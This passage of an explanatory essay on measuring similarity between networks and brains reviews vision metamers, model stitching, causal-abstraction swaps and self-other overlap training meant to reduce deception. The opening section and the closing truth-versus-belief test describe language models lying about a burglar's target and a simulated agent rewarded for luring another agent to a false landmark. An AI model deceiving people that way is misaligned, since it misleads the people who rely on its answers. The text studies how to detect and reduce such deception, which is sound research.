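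Changing the story could separate the two explanations. Suppose that in the new story the model still wants the expensive object, but Bob asks where he left his cheap umbrella. An honest model would name the room with the umbrella, while a model that answers as though advising itself would name the room with the expensive object. The burglar story can't distinguish them because both would give the same answer, just as networks that used different features gave the same answers when every picture contained the telltale pixel.

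Telling real deception from a habitual answer is difficult in general. A 2026 Anthropic blog post on lie detection cites an argument to this effect and describes a more demanding generalisation test. Anthropic's researchers got models to lie in 12 settings, trained them on half of the types of lie to report whether they had lied, and tested them on the rest. Researchers could test self-other overlap similarly, by training on one kind of deception and measuring other kinds that don't involve hidden objects.

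We also can't tell whether greater overlap caused the change. The honesty prompt shows that a simple instruction doesn't work, but it isn't a control for the fine-tuning. A control closer to shuffled brain data would apply the same loss to pairs of prompts about two other people, such as Alice and Bob. If deceptive answers fell just as much, the overlap between self and other could not be the reason.

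The measurements of overlap are mixed too. To check whether the effect had spread beyond the trained layer, the researchers measured the average difference between self and other activity across the MLP layers. It fell from 0.107 to 0.078 in Mistral and from 0.593 to 0.315 in CalmeRys, but stayed at 0.527 in Gemma, although Gemma's deceptive answers fell by more than 90 points. The researchers then looked at Gemma's attention layers and found that the difference had fallen from 11 to 7.67. The change may have taken place there, but a measurement chosen after the planned one failed is weaker evidence.

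#### Losing the difference between self and other

The training could also remove distinctions between itself and others that a useful assistant needs. If someone asks for a coffee, the assistant should bring that person a coffee, not get one for itself. Greater overlap might produce something like empathy without good judgement. An AI system distressed by human suffering could try to end the suffering in ways that people would find horrifying.

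Carauleanu and colleagues tested for one kind of confusion with a scenario called Perspectives, in which the model and Bob have seen the same object in different places and the model has to say where Bob thinks it is. After training, Mistral and Gemma still answered every question correctly, and CalmeRys scored 95.2%. This shows that the models could still keep track of what Bob believed, but the scenario didn't test whether they could separate what Bob wanted from what they wanted, which the coffee example requires.

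The researchers also tried the method on a small simulated agent that moves around a flat space, and the problem is easier to see there. This agent, the blue one, knows which of two landmarks is the goal, and a red agent follows it. In one version, the blue agent earns a reward for luring the red agent to the false landmark. The "self" activity is the blue agent's activity when the red agent is out of range, and the "other" activity is what it would be if the red agent were nearby. The overlap is high when the two activities are similar.

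Average overlap distinguished deceptive agents from honest ones with 94% accuracy over 100 to 500 episodes, and with 100% accuracy over longer runs. Training the deceptive agent for greater overlap also made it behave much more like the honest one. But the honest agent had no reason to react to the red agent, because its only task was to reach the goal. A blue agent that slowed down to help the red agent would also show low overlap. The score may therefore measure whether an agent takes others into account, whatever its reason.

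Carauleanu and colleagues recognise the danger. For the simulated agent, they added a term to the loss that penalises large changes from its original movements:

loss = difference between self and other activity + difference from original movements

The researchers expect future work on language models to include a similar term. They trained only one layer of the language models and used narrow prompts to limit the damage. They acknowledge that a model might become confused only on the training prompts, and suggest adding paraphrases and translations to make that less likely. They also acknowledge that a model might deceive itself, but argue that false beliefs would probably make it perform worse.

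Critics also object that treating self and others alike often conflicts with the model's other training objectives, so more training should remove it. Supporters of the method accept that this pressure exists but expect other incentives to outweigh it, as they seem to in people. Researchers could settle this for a particular model by continuing its ordinary training and then measuring overlap and deception again. No independent team appears to have published a replication of the original results.

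### Separate measurements under new conditions

All three lines of research measure function separately from the similarity they try to change, so they are more informative than a high similarity score alone. They vary in how different their tests are from the training and in what they rule out.

| | Vision | Values | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity that researchers changed or compared | Activity in a network and in monkey IT | Similarity tables of models and people | Activity about self and about others |
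| Separate measure of function | Accuracy under attack, agreement with people's errors | Moral scores of chosen actions | Whether the model names the true room |
| Test least like the training | A different kind of photograph | 25 new actions | Treasure hunt and escape room |
| Most useful comparison | Shuffled and pixel-based targets, in similar studies | Reward for longer descriptions | Honesty prompt without fine-tuning |

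The tests in the bottom two rows matter most for alignment. New photographs are a reasonable test of a vision network because engineers can collect many kinds and count the mistakes. Honesty is harder to test because the worrying cases are when a model has a strong reason to deceive and a good chance of getting away with it. Carauleanu and colleagues propose testing their method on models that have learned to hide their intentions over long periods. A fall in deception in those models, with the Alice-and-Bob training as a control, would be much stronger evidence than a fall in deception in the burglar story.

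## Tests that swap activity or design new inputs

Researchers can also test a match without retraining the model. They can design inputs that should produce a particular response, or overwrite part of a system's activity while it runs. Both interventions can reveal differences that passive comparison misses.

Suppose two systems each contain two units, and the second unit always gives the same response as the first. System A's output copies the first unit, and system B's output copies the second. The systems have the same activity and the same output on every input, so a researcher can't tell them apart with any similarity score. But if the researcher holds the first unit at zero, A's output falls to zero and B's doesn't change.

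Researchers can rarely set the activity of chosen cells in a human brain, but they can choose what a person sees or reads. Designed inputs can separate features that usually occur together, as removing the telltale pixel did. A model is also less likely to predict a response correctly by luck when the input is unlike those used to fit it.

### Inputs designed to drive the brain

In 2019, Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo used an image-recognition network to control cells in area V4 of the monkey brain. They fitted the network to the cells' responses to ordinary images, then used it to design images that it predicted would make chosen cells fire as strongly as possible. The new images made the cells fire beyond their usual range. The method should have failed if the network had predicted V4 responses only because of some accident of the ordinary images.

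"Whether you understand how the model works or not, it's already useful", one of the researchers says in Neuroscience News' *Artificial neural networks can be used to drive brain activity*. The team hoped that controlling brain activity this way might eventually help to treat mood disorders, according to Medical Xpress' *Study shows that artificial neural networks can be used* (2019). For that purpose, a model has to predict how an image will affect brain activity, but it doesn't need to work as the brain does.

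Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, did something similar with sentences. Five people read 1,000 varied six-word sentences during fMRI. The researchers averaged activity across each person's left-hemisphere language areas to get one number per sentence, and fitted a weighted sum of GPT2-XL's activity to predict that number. They then searched about 1.8 million sentences for the 250 with the highest predicted response, such as "Turin loves me not, nor will", and the 250 with the lowest, such as "We were sitting on the couch".

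Three new people read these sentences mixed in with the original 1,000. Their response was 85.7% higher for the "drive" sentences than for the original sentences, and 97.5% lower for the "suppress" sentences. When four more people read the sentences in blocks of one kind, the response was 12.9% higher and 56.6% lower. The direction of the effect is well supported, but its size depends heavily on the experiment's design. For single sentences, predictions and responses correlated at 0.43, and the researchers estimated that even a perfect model could reach only 0.62 with such noisy data.

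Tuckute and colleagues also altered sentences step by step to raise or lower the predicted response. The altered sentences raised the response in two people's language areas to 57% above the ordinary level, but failed to suppress it. Many had become something like lists of words, which the model had never been fitted on.

Much of the success could be explained by how unusual the sentences are, since the drive sentences are strange and the suppress sentences are ordinary. Among the original 1,000 sentences, the response correlated at −0.41 with people's ratings of how common each sentence was. GPT2-XL's predictions for the same sentences correlated with the new people's responses at only 0.30. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first uses an average over ten people, which is less noisy than an average over three. Still, a model that had learned only to detect unusual sentences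 might have picked out many of the same ones. A version that used BERT, a language model that reads in both directions, also predicted responses to the original sentences well, so the result isn't evidence for GPT2-XL's way of processing language in particular.

The experiment shows that the match extends to new people and to sentences well outside the original range, which a score on the usual held-out sentences could not have shown. The model had to predict only one number per sentence, so the experiment doesn't show how the brain combines the words.

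### Images that only the model recognises

Researchers can also design inputs to look for differences. Suppose one stage of a network has a single unit that adds the brightness of two pixels. It responds with 4 to the images (3, 1), (1, 3) and (4, 0), so every later stage responds identically to all three. A person might see three different pictures. A similarity score calculated on natural photographs may miss such differences.

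Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, searched for images of this kind. They started with random noise and adjusted it until it produced almost the same activity at a chosen stage of the network as a natural image did. They call the result a model metamer. The networks had no feedback connections, so the later stages also matched, and the network gave both images the same label. People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories.

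If a network ignores only what people ignore, people should recognise its metamers. People usually recognised metamers made from the networks' early stages. They did little better than guessing with metamers from the last stages of all ten standard vision networks in the first experiments, and many of those images looked like noise. The ten networks included those then ranked first, second and fourth on Brain-Score for predicting brain activity. The same pattern held for sound metamers made from networks trained to recognise spoken words.

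Across 26 vision networks, how well people recognised the metamers did not correlate significantly with Brain-Score results for any of four visual areas. Noise can't easily explain this, since both measurements were reliable enough to reveal a correlation as high as 0.92 for IT.

Training networks to rely less on texture did not make their metamers more recognisable to people. Adversarial training did, although people still recognised the late-stage metamers less well than natural images. Robustness to attack itself does not seem to have caused the improvement. Robustness correlated at 0.73 with how recognisable the metamers were across all 26 networks, but mostly because adversarially trained networks did better on both. In a separate set of 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not significant.

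Other networks also tended to fail on the metamers that people couldn't recognise. Much of what a network ignores therefore seems to be a quirk of that network rather than a requirement of the task. People might have quirks of their own, which would make the test unfair, but nobody can yet generate metamers for a human brain to check. Feather and colleagues reply that changes in training and design removed some of the networks' quirks, so a system can recognise objects without them.

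Failing this test is strong evidence that a network's late stages do not behave like human vision on new inputs. Passing would show little, because a model that only copied its input would also pass. The test is therefore most useful alongside one that a copying model would fail, such as predicting activity in IT.

### Brain recordings inside a network

If a network layer does the same job as a brain region, the region's activity should be able to replace the layer's. Sexton and Love (2022) tested this with VGG-16 in *Reassessing hierarchical correspondences between brain and deep networks through direct interface*. They fitted a weighted sum that translated brain activity into one layer's activity for the same images. For new images, they fed the translated recordings into that layer and ran the rest of the network. If the region and the layer did the same job, the network should have identified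 the object without receiving the image.

It did so better than chance with recordings from every region tested in two human fMRI datasets. Surprisingly, every region, even V1, worked best with late layers, rather than following the usual order in which early visual areas match early layers. Recordings from V4 and IT in monkeys gave the same result, although the standard method found the usual order in the same recordings.

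The usual order had been one of the better reasons to think that networks and brains reach similar solutions, and this result weakens it. Both findings could be correct if most of the activity in an early area reflects simple features such as edges, while a small part carries the information needed to name the object. Linear predictivity depends mainly on the larger part.

Sexton and Love suggest that the small part arrives through feedback from later areas. They checked the timing with Granger tests on the monkey recordings. At first, overall firing in V4 predicted overall firing in IT. But when they measured how well the recordings from each area could drive the network, IT's results at first predicted V4's. We would expect this second order if information about the object arose in IT and then travelled back to V4, though a Granger test can't establish the cause.

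One objection is that brain recordings may be too noisy or incomplete to drive an early layer, whose activity is very detailed. Sexton and Love answer that noise added to one layer tended to shrink in later layers, and that image pixels worked best with the earliest layers when used in place of brain recordings. These checks show that the method doesn't inherently favor late layers, but they don't rule out the objection, because pixels contain all the detail that fMRI loses. The safer conclusion is that early visual areas contain some information about objects in a form that a late layer can use.

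The fitted translation is unlikely to have produced the result by itself, because standard classifiers applied directly to the fMRI data did no better than chance, and the translation also worked for kinds of object left out of the fitting. But the network's later layers named the object, so the test can't show that the rest of the brain uses the information the same way.

### Joining two networks

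Model stitching applies the same idea to two artificial networks, using a small translator to connect the front half of one to the back half of the other. Researchers usually call the two networks compatible if the combined network is at least as accurate as the one that supplied the back half.

To test whether compatible networks use the same information, Smith and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits with coloured backgrounds. Only the digit's shape predicted the right answer in one network's training images, and only the colour did in another's. They then trained the translator on images in which colour and shape always indicated the same digit. They could join the front of the colour network to the back of the shape network at every layer they tried, and the combined network was more accurate than the shape network alone.

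The colour network might still have passed on some information about shape. Smith and colleagues ruled this out by using plain patches of colour with no digit at all, and then went further:

| Front | Back | Accuracy when joined | Accuracy of the back's own network on its own task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain colours | Grey digits | 100% | 99.0% |
| Clusters of random numbers | Photographs (ImageNet) | 97–100% from the third block of layers onwards | 76.1% |
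| Ten kinds of photograph | Birdsong | 88.4% at the last layer | 78.0% |
| Photographs with misleading texture | Photographs (ImageNet) | At most 49.2% | 76.1% |

The translator seems to need only activity that already falls into separate clusters, one per category, which it can then map to whichever labels the training requires. When Smith and colleagues made the random clusters overlap more, accuracy fell. They also joined a network to itself and trained the translator to label every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on. This worked too, especially in the later layers, so a successful join doesn't even show that the activity means the same thing in both halves. The failure in the bottom row is also hard to interpret, since training the translator better might have fixed it.

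*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) attributes these false matches to the usual test's failure to check what each network ignores. The test is too lenient when the translator is trained only to produce the right output. Training the translator to reproduce the second network's activity at the join can make the test too strict, because that activity includes detail the later layers don't use. The paper proposes training the joined network to match the second network's activity from the join up to its second-to-last layer.

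This distinction favours Sexton and Love's experiment, which is in effect stitching with a brain as the front half. In their main analysis, they fitted the translation to the layer's activity rather than to the correct labels, which left less room for the fitting to create a connection that wasn't already there.

### Swapping activity to test an algorithm

An interchange intervention tests whether a network follows a particular algorithm. The researcher writes down an algorithm the network might follow and guesses which part of the network's activity holds one of the algorithm's intermediate results. The researcher then runs the network on one input, replaces that part of the activity with its value from a second input, and lets the network finish. If the algorithm and the guessed location are both right, the network's output should match the algorithm's output when the same intermediate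 result is swapped.

One task is to answer "yes" if two pairs of letters are both matched or both unmatched, and "no" otherwise. An algorithm could check the left pair, check the right pair, and answer "yes" if the two results agree.

| | Left pair matches? | Right pair matches? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First input: AA BC | Yes | No | No |
| Second input: AB CC | No | Yes | No |
| First input with the left result from the second | No | No | Yes |

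Neither input has the answer "yes", so a network that copied the second input's answer would fail the test. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, which *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) defines as the proportion of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), an early example, ran 154 sets of swaps on BERT, pairing each of an algorithm's 14 steps with each of 11 layers. But networks often spread a result over many units, so swapping whole units may move too much or too little. Later methods therefore use a mapping that gathers the result into a few coordinates, swap those coordinates, and then reverse the mapping. The mapping is usually a rotation trained to make the swaps succeed.

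A high score shows that changing the chosen activity changes the output in the way the algorithm requires. Neither a similarity score nor a successful stitch can show this. How much the score reveals about the mechanism depends on how flexible the mapping is allowed to be.

### When any algorithm fits

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the mapping may be as complicated as one likes, it can make almost any network appear to follow any algorithm for a task that the network solves. The proof assumes that:

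- the possible inputs can be listed, as pieces of text can
- every input produces its own distinct activity in each layer
- some pattern of activity in each layer can produce each possible output
- the network has enough units, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's steps

These conditions are fairly mild. If every input has its own pattern of activity, a complicated mapping can identify the input from that pattern, as a lookup table would, and then supply whatever pattern makes the later layers give the required answer. The researcher then credits the network with a computation that the mapping performs.

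In practice, the problem extends to networks that can't do the task. Sutter and colleagues gave Pythia language models incomplete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks the order of the names. With a flexible nonlinear mapping, models with random weights scored 100% on the swaps. A small random network also scored over 80% on a version of the matching-pairs task, where guessing gives about 50%.

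Linear mappings gave more sensible results. In the largest Pythia model tested, their score rose roughly as the model learned the task and came close to 100% only at the end of training. The nonlinear mappings also failed when the test sentences used names missing from the mappings' training data, which suggests that they had memorised the names.

The obvious reply is to restrict the mappings. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) calls the translations the proof needs "rather gerrymandered", but points out that a theory concerned only with the effects of interventions gives no reason to exclude them. The reason has to come from elsewhere, such as evidence about how networks store information. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear mappings when there is reason to think the network stores the feature linearly. Some features appear to be stored in other ways,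 and a linear mapping could miss them.

Linear mappings can also produce false matches. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that they can do this by combining causally unrelated features into an imitation of the proposed variable. In one task, a somewhat more flexible mapping made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) lists some partial remedies, such as assigning each variable a separate part of the network and changing several variables at once. Running the same search on an untrained network is a useful control, because a high score there must come largely from the mapping.

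These precautions would matter in a test of whether a model's answers depend on what is true or on what people believe. Suppose a researcher finds activity that seems to represent truth. The model reads "Paris is in France", which is true and widely believed, and the researcher replaces that activity with its value for "Lightning never strikes the same place twice", which is false but also widely believed. The model's answer about Paris should change from "true" to "false" if the activity represents truth and the answer depends on it, but should stay the same if the activity represents popular belief. The researcher would need to fit the mapping on other topics and repeat the swaps in cases where the model has something to gain by lying, since its answers might then depend on different activity.
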